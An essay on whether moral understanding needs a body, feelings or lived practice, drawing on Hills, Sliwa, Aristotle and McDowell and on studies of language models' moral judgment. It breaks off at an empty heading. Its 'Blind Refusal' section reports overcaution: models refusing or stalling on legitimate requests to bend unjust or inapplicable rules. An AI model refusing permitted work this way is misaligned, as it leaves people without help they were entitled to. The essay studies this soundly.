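# Whether moral understanding requires a body, felt experience and lived practice, and what this means for AI

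## What moral understanding is and what it might require

Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that lets someone explain the verdict and judge new cases. Philosophers usually think it is more than a set of correct moral opinions, and many doubt that anyone could have it without having lived a certain sort of life. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to do it, comes only with experience of acting. David Hume traced moral judgment to feeling, and philosophers who follow him are called sentimentalists. Both ideas are still current. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accounts of human moral judgment usually include emotional evaluation, embodied experience, social learning and participation in shared norms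 as well as inference.

A language model, a computer program that learns from text and answers in text, does not obviously have a body, felt experience or lived practice. Whether it could still understand morality depends partly on facts about language models, and at least as much on what understanding is and what people mean when they say it requires these things.

### The nurse and the dying man

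A man is dying in hospital and probably has a day or two left. He and his son have not spoken for years. In the night he asks the nurse whether his son has called, but the son has not.

She could say yes, and he might sleep. She could say no and carry on with her round. Or she could say no, sit down, and ask whether he would like her to ring his son or write something down for him. Suppose the third choice is right and the lie would be wrong, because he is still deciding what to do about his son, and a false answer would take that decision away from him when he has almost no time left to make it. Readers who think a kind lie is permissible here can reverse the verdict and supply their own reason, and everything below will still apply.

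A nurse who thinks a particular lie would be wrong has a moral belief, even if she is guessing. If a senior colleague with sound judgment told her it would be wrong, she probably has moral knowledge, and if the colleague added the reason, she may also know why. Moral understanding seems to require that she also see how the reason bears on the lie, and what would change if the facts were different.

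Moral agency is different from moral understanding. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which roughly means something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler treats understanding as one of four capacities that agency requires, along with acting intentionally, having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons. Understanding does not guarantee good conduct, since a nurse who sees exactly why a lie is wrong may still tell it. People can also act well without understanding. Semler imagines someone who identifies the right reasons, weighs them and acts on them by following a moral rulebook, with no idea why the rulebook is right. The distinction between agency and understanding matters for AI because showing that nobody could sensibly blame a machine does not show that the machine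 cannot understand morality.

### Hills's six abilities

Much of the recent debate starts from an account that Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, published in 2009. It grew out of a puzzle about taking people's word for things. Hardly anyone minds trusting a friend on whether animals can suffer. Trusting the same friend that eating them is wrong, and leaving it there, seems odd, even if the friend is right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, answers that the person who merely trusts may gain knowledge and still lack understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, someone must judge that it is wrong, judge correctly what makes it wrong, and have six abilities. On the ward they come to this:

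1. The nurse can follow somebody else's explanation. When the day nurse mentions that the man is still making up his mind about his son, she sees how that counts against the lie.
2. She can explain the point in her own words, to a student who missed the conversation, say.
3. She can get from the reason to the verdict. If she had heard only that he would use her answer to decide what to do about his son, she would work out that a false yes was wrong.
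4. She can do the same when the facts shift a little. A woman on the ward asks whether anyone has agreed to take her dog. Nobody has, but there is a neighbour the woman could still ask. The nurse concludes that a false yes would be wrong here too.
5. She can get from the verdict back to the right reason. If the student asks why she shouldn't lie to the man, she mentions his decision and not the hospital's policy on honesty.
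6. She can do that for the shifted case as well. If she hears only that a colleague was wrong to reassure the woman about the dog, she can say what was wrong with it.

Hills thinks each ability is necessary and suspects that together they are enough, provided the verdict is true and the reason is the real one.

The abilities that involve the dog are especially important because they separate understanding from a good memory. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations, and the other calculates it from Newton's laws. On an imagined test, the table scores 83 per cent and the formula 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Yet only the formula explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and the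 table gives no answer for a time that isn't in it. In the same way, a nurse with a stock of approved replies could outscore a thoughtful colleague on the usual questions but not know how to respond when somebody asked about a dog.

Hills compares moral understanding to know-how such as swimming, which people rarely pick up from being told and have to develop through practice. This doesn't show that understanding requires a lived life, because it concerns how people acquire the six abilities on Hills's list and doesn't add a seventh. Hills's comparison also leaves open that the practice could consist largely of explaining and judging cases.

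Semler finds that the same list requires only reasoning and applying moral concepts to new situations, not consciousness. Nothing on it requires a body either. So anyone who accepts Hills's list but wants to exclude machines has to show that machines lack one of the six abilities, or that Hills left something out.

### Sliwa's alternative

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks that Hills's account leaves out a good deal and also demands too much. She distinguishes a capacity, such as colour vision, from the results of using it, such as seeing that an apple is red. Likewise, a general capacity for moral understanding differs from understanding on a particular occasion why a lie would be wrong. Sliwa takes the capacity for moral understanding to be the ability to acquire moral knowledge when the relevant evidence is available. On her view, understanding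 on an occasion is just having enough knowledge of why the act is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context.

Sliwa measures knowledge by the possibilities a person can tell apart. A doctor and a layperson hear that a friend has died of small cell carcinoma, and both believe it. The layperson can now rule out a car crash and a heart attack. The doctor can also rule out other kinds of lung cancer, so the same words have taught her more. A student nurse who hears that lying to a dying man would be cruel is in the layperson's position. She can't yet tell the cruelty of taking away his decision from the cruelty of raising false hopes. On Sliwa's view, she needs more knowledge rather than a different kind of mental state, and enough conversations with a senior nurse might supply it. This matters for machines that learn from text, because it means enough testimony can sometimes add up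 to understanding. But Sliwa points out that victims of stalking knew how they were being wronged before the word entered common usage in the early 1990s, and could not fully convey it. She thinks that in some cases no finite amount of testimony would be enough.

Sliwa's best-known disagreement with Hills concerns a woman Sliwa calls Julie. Julie is honest, caring and kind, and she does the right thing in any situation because she responds to the features that make it right. If someone asks her why, she may shrug and say that it would be unkind not to. On the ward, Julie would sit down with the man and offer to ring his son, but she would explain herself badly afterwards. By Hills's list, Julie lacks moral understanding. Sliwa thinks that Julie plainly understands and can even guide other people, by example or by asking questions that bring out what they had overlooked.

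Sliwa seems right that being articulate is a separate skill, since many good nurses would do poorly in an ethics seminar. But something has to distinguish Julie from a person with kind habits who has never faced a case where those habits lead to the wrong act. One obvious test is to change the situation and see whether her response changes with it. This comes close to Hills's requirement that people reach the right conclusion in similar cases, except that Julie meets it through what she does. The main dispute is over whether she must also be able to explain her response. Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they explain fluently and researchers have to find out whether the explanations reflect any understanding.

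Sliwa also gives a role to first-hand experience, which Hills's list leaves out. Her example is George Orwell's account of walking behind a condemned prisoner in Burma. When the man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, Orwell saw the wrongness of cutting a life short, without reasoning his way there. Sliwa argues that such experience supplies detail that no description can match, and that some experiences may be essential for knowing what a wrong is like for the person who suffers it. They also leave people able to remember and imagine what they went through, and to recognise it when it happens to somebody else. A nurse whose own father died waiting for a call would probably understand the man's question better than her colleagues do.

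None of this shows that moral understanding always requires feeling. Sliwa counts perception, imagination, emotion and reasoning as sources of moral knowledge, and holds that a person with impaired emotional responses may compensate by reasoning better. Semler builds on this, arguing that if there are several ways to reach moral understanding, a being without consciousness lacks one of them and must rely on the others.

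Both accounts contain a condition that a machine might fail to meet for reasons unrelated to bodies or feelings. Hills requires a judgment that the act is wrong, and Sliwa requires knowledge, which she treats as a mental state that the agent can draw on when acting. Philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether current AI systems have any beliefs.

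### A body, feelings and a history

People who doubt that a machine could understand the dying man often mention its lack of a body, feelings and a life together, but a being could have any one of these without the other two.

Having a body can mean being able to sense and move, as a delivery robot can, or being alive and vulnerable to harm, as an oak is. As far as anyone knows, neither feels anything, and neither has a history of people correcting its conduct.

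Felt experience means states that feel like something to be in, such as pain or grief. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. A program on a server that felt pain from the moment it started and did nothing else would have felt experience without a body of its own or any dealings with anyone. This description makes sense, though some philosophers would deny that such a program is possible.

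Lived practice means a history of acting among others, taking correction and bearing the results. A scheduling program could work with a hospital ward's staff by text message for ten years, adjusting when they correct it and losing some of its permissions when it makes a bad mistake. It has no body, and we can suppose it feels nothing. If losing permissions is enough to count as bearing the results, the program bears them. If it also has to mind losing them, then lived practice already includes felt experience, and an argument that moral understanding requires practice is also an argument that it requires feeling.

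A philosophical zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a human being that has the same body and upbringing and functions in exactly the same way, but feels nothing. The idea separates felt experience from the body and lived practice. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction by treating the right history and the right subjective experience as optional additions to an account of understanding, which a theorist can adopt separately or together. Their scheme has no separate category for the body, so anyone who thinks a body matters has to say whether it matters for what it lets a being do, for the history it makes possible or for what it feels like to have one.

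### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that moral understanding requires a body, felt experience or lived practice can be a causal claim about how humans develop it. For example, children learn what is wrong with lying by lying, getting caught and being lied to. This leaves open whether moral understanding can be acquired in other ways, as vitamin D can come from a tablet even though most people get it from sunlight.

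The claim is much stronger on a constitutive reading, where nothing without the required feature could understand morality, whatever else it could do. Semler warns against inferring this from the human case, where feeling and moral judgment often occur together. Every undisputed example of moral understanding comes from a creature with a body, feelings and a past, but those creatures also share many other features that nobody thinks essential.

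A more modest claim is that only the fullest moral understanding requires a body, felt experience or lived practice. In Semler's example, a man understands disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, though he could already reason about it and avoid being disloyal himself. Since nobody understands anything completely, anyone who makes this claim needs to explain what the missing part contributes. The nurse whose father died waiting may understand more than her colleague, even if both know what to say to the man.

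### Training a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers have it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The model can then continue almost any text, including arguments about lies and deathbeds, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it to do so, first on examples of good answers. They then have it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from other models that stand in for raters or apply written principles, or from automatic checks on problems with a known solution. Developers then usually stop adjusting the numbers,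 so the model does not change as people use it, although it may have access to the internet, other tools or notes from earlier conversations.

### The argument against machines

With that in place, the general argument is short:

1. Moral understanding requires X, where X is a body, felt experience or lived practice.
2. Language models lack X.
3. So language models do not have moral understanding.

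Semler cites more than a dozen works on artificial moral agency whose arguments rely on consciousness, explicitly or implicitly. For instance, Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that understanding wrongness requires experiencing moral emotions.

If "requires" is constitutive, the conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument depends mostly on the first premise. Semler asks anyone who defends that premise for felt experience to explain why knowing that pain is bad, without ever having felt any, is not enough to understand why hurting people is wrong. They must also explain why acquaintance with pain would help with morality more broadly. In support, Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why the act was wrong, and offers compensation. What does it fail to understand? A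 reader who already thinks that feeling is part of understanding will reply that the zombie only behaves as if it understood, so the example is less decisive than it looks. Semler accepts that the argument is not definitive, and that the possibility of moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative because no such being exists. The argument does put the burden of proof on the people who say that something is impossible, which is probably where it belongs.

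If "requires" describes only how people acquire moral understanding, the conclusion no longer follows. It follows only that a language model has not acquired it in the same way. This is still some evidence, because when every known case of an ability came about in one way, a claim to have acquired it in another deserves closer scrutiny, and good answers alone may not be enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that when current systems answer moral questions successfully, this does not show that they have the understanding that would normally produce such answers. Successful answers also do not show that the understanding is absent.

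If only the fullest understanding requires X, the argument shows that a language model's understanding is at best incomplete. The model could still understand the nurse's situation better than some nurses do. Whether the gap matters then depends on the task, and showing that it matters requires identifying which questions the model would get wrong, or which features of the case it would miss, because it lacks X.

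The premise that language models lack something moral understanding requires also has to be assessed separately for each proposed requirement. It is best supported for bodies, since a model on a server has no body that senses and moves, let alone a living one, though engineers have put language models in control of robots. The premise is debatable for lived practice, because models produce answers and have them corrected during post-training, and those who defend the premise need to explain why this isn't enough. For felt experience, there is no agreed test of whether language models have it.

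## Noticing what matters in a particular case

The six abilities on Hills's list all start from a reason or a verdict that somebody has already stated, but nobody states one for the nurse on the ward. When the dying man asks about his son, she also has a drip to change, a round to finish and a patient in the next bed who wants the light off. She has to notice for herself that the man's unfinished decision is what matters. Many philosophers think that moral understanding consists largely of this noticing, and that no set of rules could replace it. Some have concluded that no machine could do it.

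### Aristotle on perception and equity

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses diet to explain why particulars matter. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthy, while a person who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Practical wisdom should include both general and particular knowledge, but if a person can have only one, Aristotle prefers the particular, because people always act in particular situations.

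Deliberation can go wrong about a general truth or about the particular case. A person may not know that heavy water is bad, or may not know that the water in front of them is heavy. Learning another general truth doesn't cure the second mistake, because the person would have to apply that truth too. Reasoning has to stop somewhere, and Aristotle thinks it stops in a kind of perception. He compares it to recognizing that a figure is a triangle, which people do without an argument, and distinguishes it from sight and hearing. He makes a similar point about blame in Book II of the Nicomachean Ethics. Anyone can get angry, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, at the right time and to the right extent. Reasoning can't fix in advance how far someone may stray before they deserve blame, because that depends on the particular facts, which people have to judge by perception.

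The triangle example suggests that this kind of "perception" doesn't require a body. Someone who learned all the facts about the ward from a letter could still see, or fail to see, what they meant taken together. But Aristotle thinks the ability comes only with experience, which is why he holds that young people can be good at geometry but never practically wise.

Laws have the same problem with particular cases. A lawmaker has to write in general terms, and on some matters no general statement is right every time. When the wording gives the wrong result in a case the lawmaker didn't foresee, equity means correcting it to match what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. Suppose the hospital ends visiting at eight so that patients can sleep, and the son arrives at eleven. A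 nurse who lets him in quietly is doing what the person who wrote the rule would have wanted. She has to know what the rule is for and notice that tonight is an exception, so equity takes more than sympathy. Aristotle counts equity as a form of justice, and says that the equitable person tends to take less than their share even when the law is on their side.

### McDowell's argument

The philosopher John McDowell built these remarks into an argument that much of the later debate relies on. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) begins with a kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it. Since this is no accident, she must be sensitive to what situations require, and a sensitivity that reliably gets things right is a form of knowledge. This sensitivity must cover more than kindness, because someone who is kind without regard to fairness or honesty will often do the wrong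 thing. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single ability to see what a situation calls for.

One objection is that two people could see the same thing and only one of them act on it, so virtue must be perception plus a good desire. McDowell replies that they don't see quite the same thing. The nurse's wish to finish her round is normally a good reason to keep walking. If she sees the man's question as a fully virtuous person would, that wish stops counting as a reason at all, rather than being outweighed. McDowell's word for this is "silenced". A colleague who sits down with the man while still tempted to finish her round does the right thing, but on McDowell's view her perception is a little clouded.

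The next step is uncodifiability, the claim that no finite set of rules captures what a wise person would judge right in every case. McDowell finds it implausible that any adult's moral outlook could be reduced to such rules. However carefully someone wrote down their principles, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to that person. This matters for the nurse because, if her knowledge were a set of principles, she would need perception only to supply the facts to which she applied them.

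McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain how someone like the nurse can judge consistently from one patient to the next without a rule. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both what the teacher meant and what he is doing now. The teacher could give him another formula, but he could misread that too. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because they share a training and a sense of what counts as the same, not because a formula guarantees it. If arithmetic depends on this, the lack of a formula for kindness doesn't show that kind people judge arbitrarily. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst, 2022), which defends McDowell on related points, likewise concludes that ordinary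 moral reasons don't need a further grounding in pure reason.

Silencing is probably the least convincing part. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it should still recognise the second patient's claim. The rest of the argument, which is the part that bears on machines, doesn't depend on silencing. McDowell doesn't mention bodies there, and he brings in feeling only as part of what people share. His list of what they share, borrowed from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, includes interests, feelings and a sense of humour.

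### From uncodifiable judgment to machines

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied uncodifiability to robots in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons that select their own targets. They argue that if moral judgment is not a matter of following a list of rules, it must take some other ability. Their candidates are the abilities to adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, to perceive facts as moral considerations, to use moral imagination, and to have moral experiences with a felt character. They think a robot could have none of these, even in principle. Only the last plainly involves felt experience, so uncodifiability by itself shows at most that moral judgment requires something besides rules, not that it requires feeling.

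*Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* (Groff and Symons, 2023) covers trained systems as well as programmed ones. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that developers could train a machine on a large set of praiseworthy decisions until it behaved well in routine situations. Aristotle calls this level natural virtue, and they call it the morality of a nice teenager. Full virtue adds practical wisdom, which includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. They say no set of if-then instructions, however long, covers that. The rule "do what the wise person would do" is short, but only a wise person can apply it.

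Groff and Symons also describe a regress. Suppose developers train a system on examples of respect for persons and examples of fairness, and a hospital then has to allocate scarce treatment in a way that can't fully honour both. Something has to determine which principle comes first. If that is a third body of training, something else has to rank it against the other two. In another example, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums, and then gets his one chance to see the band Primus. Many adults would forgive him for going, but a stubborn adolescent would insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a trained machine to do the same.

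Semler replies that arguments from uncodifiability are objections to programming by rules. Programmers have to state what kind acts have in common if they write if-then instructions, but not if they train a network on examples. This seems right as far as it goes. Networks can recognise a cat in a photograph, though nobody has written down rules for that either.

Groff and Symons would not accept this, because they think a trained system can only produce actions that derive from a probability distribution over its training set. But a nurse's judgments also derive from her training and experience, and what matters is how well they carry over to a new patient. The regress also starts only if respect and fairness are handled separately. A network trained on whole cases processes all the facts together and produces one answer, without a further principle to rank respect against fairness. That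 answer might be bad, but people can check whether it is.

Groff and Symons hold that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise doesn't consist of regular sequences of any kind, even probabilistic ones. They accept that this rules out any metaphysics that explains everything by laws and regularities. Their position is consistent, but anyone who thinks that the human brain works by physical regularities, and that some humans are wise, has already rejected the premise meant to exclude machines.

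"Codify" is also ambiguous. A trained network is a finite list of numbers plus instructions for combining them, so in one sense it is a code, but nobody could consult it as a set of moral principles. McDowell argued only that the principles people can state will not cover every case. This does not rule out a finite mechanism that keeps track of what a wise person notices, and a brain is presumably such a mechanism.

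Semler's reply still leaves open the problem of the pupil who writes 1,004. A network could agree with people on every example in its training and then judge a new one differently, and nothing in the examples would have ruled this out. If people continue from examples in the same way because they share interests and feelings, there is some reason to worry about a system that may share neither, although it has trained on an enormous record of how people with those feelings responded. So uncodifiability doesn't exclude trained networks, but it means that nobody can vouch for them by inspecting a rule, and people have to look at how they handle new cases instead.

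Matthieu Queloz has a different reason for doubting that models will handle new cases well. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), he points out that truths about the physical world support one another. A model that has learned a lot of geography can work out facts it never read, and if one text puts Lyon north of Paris, the model can correct the error from what else it has learned about France. Queloz argues that moral truth is much less systematic, because values conflict and often no further truth settles which should take priority. To the extent that this is so, a model can't use what it has learned about morality to fill gaps or catch mistakes. Suppose the nurse leaves the dying man and visits a woman with dementia, who asks where her husband is. He died years ago, and she will hear each honest answer as news. The right answer to the man doesn't settle what to say to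 her.

Moral truths can only be unsystematic to a degree. If they had no connections, the nurse could not have reasoned from the man's case to that of the woman with the dog, and nobody would have moral understanding in Hills's sense. The lack of system also makes moral questions harder for people. Queloz concludes that people should do more of the deliberating themselves where truth is less systematic. This is a claim about who should decide, and it could hold even if a model identified everything relevant to the decision.

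### What models pick out of a story

Researchers have directly tested whether models notice what matters by giving them stories that contain irrelevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with twelve stories each. In both, six language models and members of the public listed up to five morally relevant features of a story, divided 100 points among them by importance, and gave a reason for each. They also said what the character should do and what else they would want to know. Other people, who didn't know who had written each answer, then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

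The first experiment used published stories, such as the puzzle about whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. The 590 judges rated every model at least as good as the human respondents on every task. Four of the six models were significantly better than the humans at picking out relevant features. Based on the scores, a judge would prefer a list from GPT-4o, the strongest model, to a human one about 58 per cent of the time.

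For the second experiment, the researchers used twelve new stories, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one story, which doesn't contain the word "neglect", Ethan inspects homes for a cat rescue. It is a warm day after rain, a train goes by and dogs bark. Boxes cover the floors of the house, and three thin children in clothes with holes try to hug him. He reports that the home won't suit a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The question is what, if anything, Ethan should do next.

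This time 586 judges rated three of the six models significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered, and the other three about as good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of wins in these comparisons fell the most, from about 53 per cent to about 41 per cent. Once the features had been identified, no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that noticing is a separate skill and that the models of early 2025 were worse at it than at reasoning. The second set of stories was new to the models as well as more cluttered, while some of the first set had probably appeared in their training data, so either change could have caused the drop. The judges changed too, from mostly North American residents to mostly British residents. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers for each story,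 but took each model's first answer. Moral philosophers, who were added for the second experiment, did no better than the public. Perhaps a doctorate doesn't help people notice what matters, as Aristotle would have expected, or perhaps the judges couldn't tell a perceptive answer from an ordinary one.

The points system also fits poorly with McDowell's view that a virtuous person doesn't weigh everything on one scale. Respondents could leave a silenced consideration off the list, but a judge couldn't tell whether they had silenced it or failed to notice it.

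Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on this study, describes a much larger successor in his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* His group generated over 4,000 cases covering different moral values and areas of life, from close relationships to public affairs, and kept 1,000 that passed automated and human checks. Models listed the relevant features of each case, then did so again with irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript, or emotional passages from another study added as distractions. The two lists largely agreed. Lazar writes that noticing what matters in a written case seems basically solved, unless the test is too easy.

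This design fixes the main flaw of the earlier one by presenting the same case with and without the clutter. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, did badly on the cluttered versions, so the test can detect at least a gross failure. But matching lists show only that the clutter made little difference. They don't show that the first list was right, since a model that overlooked the children both times would do very well. Lazar gives no effect sizes and doesn't name the models tested, so the result is hard to compare with others.

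The emotional passages came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Psychologists have reported that people in a shopping centre are more helpful near a pleasant smell, and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw and colleagues looked for a similar effect in models. They collected 30 short passages and 30 images, each set split equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One unpleasant passage describes a drunk man at a station who smells of urine and grabs your sleeve. They put a passage before an unrelated moral question and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Two of their tests used everyday questions with short answers. In one, the model chose between two actions, one of them clearly right, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In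 the other, it judged somebody else's behaviour as good, acceptable or wrong.

| Model | Chose the right action: no passage | Neutral passage | Unpleasant passage | Judged behaviour wrong: no passage | Neutral passage | Unpleasant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
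| Qwen3 (4B) | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |

The headline finding is that Llama's score for choosing the right action fell by about 30 points. Most of that fall was not due to unpleasantness, since the neutral passages, including one about brushing one's hair, also lowered its score by 21 points on average. The other three models' scores barely changed. The results for judging other people's behaviour are more worrying. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable model in the study, called 55 per cent of the behaviour wrong at first, and 87 per cent after reading something nasty and irrelevant. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

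Lazar's models may have been unaffected by the passages that misled these simply because they are better models. Three of the four models in the table are tiny by current standards, and Shaw and colleagues say the effects might not carry over to larger ones. The two tests also measure different things. Lazar's group asked for a list of relevant features, while Shaw and colleagues looked at the probability of a one-word verdict, usually without letting the model reason first. A model might list the right features and still give a harsher verdict than they justify. One small model was allowed to reason first, but the passages still affected it. In a case about a messy roommate, its reasoning included "maybe the user is in a bad mood", which is sensible when predicting what someone will do but doesn't help in deciding what they should do.

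### What a written case has already done

All of these tests use written cases, and anyone who describes the real scene on the ward in a paragraph has to leave out nearly all of its detail. Kilov and colleagues list the ways that people who write test cases reveal what matters. They keep the relevant facts and drop the weather and the furniture. They use words like "steal" and "lie", which show what is at stake, and they end with a question that presents the situation as a dilemma. Readers also assume, as they do in conversation, that a writer mentions something because it matters.

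Adding irrelevant details to a story undoes only some of this. Ethan's story includes the weather, but it also says that the children are thin, which a visitor preoccupied with cats might never have noticed. The instructions also help, because they told the models that they would read a short story and answer questions about its moral aspects, which implied that there was something to find. Nobody tells the nurse that the man's question, one of a dozen she'll hear that hour, is the one that calls for moral thought. Lazar accepts the point, and says that anyone who has summarized a real situation in under 500 words has already done almost all of the noticing. His group has started work on first-person video for this reason.

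The habit of assuming that details are relevant also makes the distraction experiments harder to interpret. If a friend described a revolting encounter at a station and then asked what you thought of somebody's behaviour, you would probably look for a connection. A model that does the same misjudges the passage, but it is following a convention that helps readers almost everywhere else.

The comparisons between models and people therefore test a smaller skill than the one Aristotle described, though this doesn't make them unfair, because the human respondents read the same paragraphs. A model that does well shows that it can tell which of the thirty or so facts in a paragraph matter. This is part of what the nurse does. A colleague she rings for advice is in roughly the same position as the model, with only her description to go on.

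### When a rule should bend

Equity needs its own test, because a model could identify every relevant fact and still apply a rule where the rule's author would have waived it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) come closest to such a test in *Blind Refusal*. They used a model to write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the user had no excuse. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the rule was fine but the user had good reason to be exempt. The last group is closest to Aristotle's idea of equity. One of their illustrations is a park that bans vehicles and a parent whose child uses a motorised wheelchair.

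They sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, and another model judged the answers. The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience, and in 4.2 per cent of the control cases. In the rest they declined outright or offered sympathy and alternatives that left the user no better off. Some requests called for information that someone else could use to cause harm, but the models also refused 59.6 per cent of the requests that didn't.

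Models helped least often with justified exceptions, in 22.7 per cent of cases, compared with 32.9 per cent where the authority was illegitimate. This might suggest that models find equity especially difficult, but the way the category was defined may explain part of the result. The definitions include a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, an exception no sensible lawmaker would have made. The researchers screened the finished cases for obviousness, which should have removed most examples like this.

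The models often seem to have seen what was wrong with the rule and refused anyway. In 57.5 per cent of the cases where the rule was defective or the exception justified, the answer discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, compared with 4.5 per cent of the control cases. Human reviewers thought the model judging the answers credited this too generously, so the true figure is probably lower. Pattison and colleagues take these refusals to mean that something overrides the models' moral competence.

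A more charitable explanation for the refusals is that a model can't check what it is told. The nurse who lets the son in at eleven can see him and knows whose son he is, but a model has only one side of a story from a stranger. If the story is false, making an exception just breaks the rule. The researchers made sure that a careful reader could tell from each request that the exception was warranted, but real users' stories come with no such guarantee, and a cautious adviser might reasonably decline. This would justify some caution in every model, but it doesn't explain why the models differ so much. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off helped in 9.7 per cent of the cases where help was appropriate. Grok 4 helped in 58.0 per cent, but also in 33.5 per cent of the control cases, so it was mostly just more willing to break rules. Claude and Gemini were best at telling the two kinds of case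 apart. Lazar thinks the refusals come from post-training, not from an inability to see the exception, and he particularly blames OpenAI's written instructions for its models.

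## Learning through practice, in people and in trained models

A nurse on her first night shift might well keep a patient's son out until morning because the sign says visiting ends at eight. After ten years, she would let him in without much thought. Aristotle believed that people acquire this kind of judgment by acting repeatedly under the guidance of others who already have it, which philosophers call habituation. If nothing can replace that practice, a language model that has read about thousands of night shifts but never worked one has missed the essential part of learning such judgment.

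### Builders and lyre players

Aristotle opens Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by contrasting character with what nature fixes. Nobody can train a stone to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. People don't acquire eyesight by looking either, since they have the ability before they use it. But they have to practise a craft before they have the skill. They become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and Aristotle thinks they become just people by doing just things. Playing badly makes them bad players, so learners need a teacher, and the habits they form as children make an enormous difference.

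In II.4, Aristotle asks how someone can do just things before being just. He answers that a person can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because somebody dictated it, without knowing grammar. Similarly, someone can do what a just person would do without acting justly. To act justly, she must also know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. A student nurse who sits with a dying man because her supervisor is watching doesn't choose the act for its own sake. If she does it for him tonight but would walk past him after a bad day, her character isn't firm. Aristotle adds that knowledge matters much less for virtue than choice and character, which come only from doing the acts repeatedly. He compares people who would rather discuss virtue than practice it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but follow none of the instructions.

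Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, argues that habituation is a way of coming to know something as well as a training of behaviour. He starts from Aristotle's remark in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.4 that students of ethics need a good upbringing because it gives them "the that", the knowledge that certain acts are noble or just. "The because" is the explanation of why they are, and a person who has it can work out what to do as circumstances vary. Burnyeat thinks "the that" consists mostly of judgments about particular acts, since Aristotle doubts that neat rules can capture what is noble or just.

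Suppose a child's parents tell her that it is just to share, and she believes them. In Burnyeat's view, she hasn't yet learned this for herself. With guidance she shares her things, comes to enjoy it, and eventually enjoys it because it is just rather than because somebody praises her. She can then say "I have learned that it is just to share" and mean more than that she was taught it. She still can't explain why it is just. When she can, the explanation will correct some of her earlier judgments.

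On this reading, habituation trains feelings as well as conduct, so a being that enjoyed nothing could not be habituated, however many corrections it received. This is probably the best Aristotelian argument for tying moral understanding to felt experience, but it supports a conclusion about virtue better than one about understanding. Aristotle's self-controlled person does the right thing while wanting to do something else, and Aristotle doesn't deny that she knows what is right. She could have all six of Hills's abilities and take no pleasure in using them.

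"Practice" can also mean either gaining experience or forming good habits, and a person can do one without the other. According to *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle connects experience (*empeiria*) closely with good habits but gives them different roles in moral development. A nurse with thirty years' experience could have terrible priorities, and one with an excellent upbringing could have no idea how dying people usually talk about their families.

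### Must an expert be able to explain?

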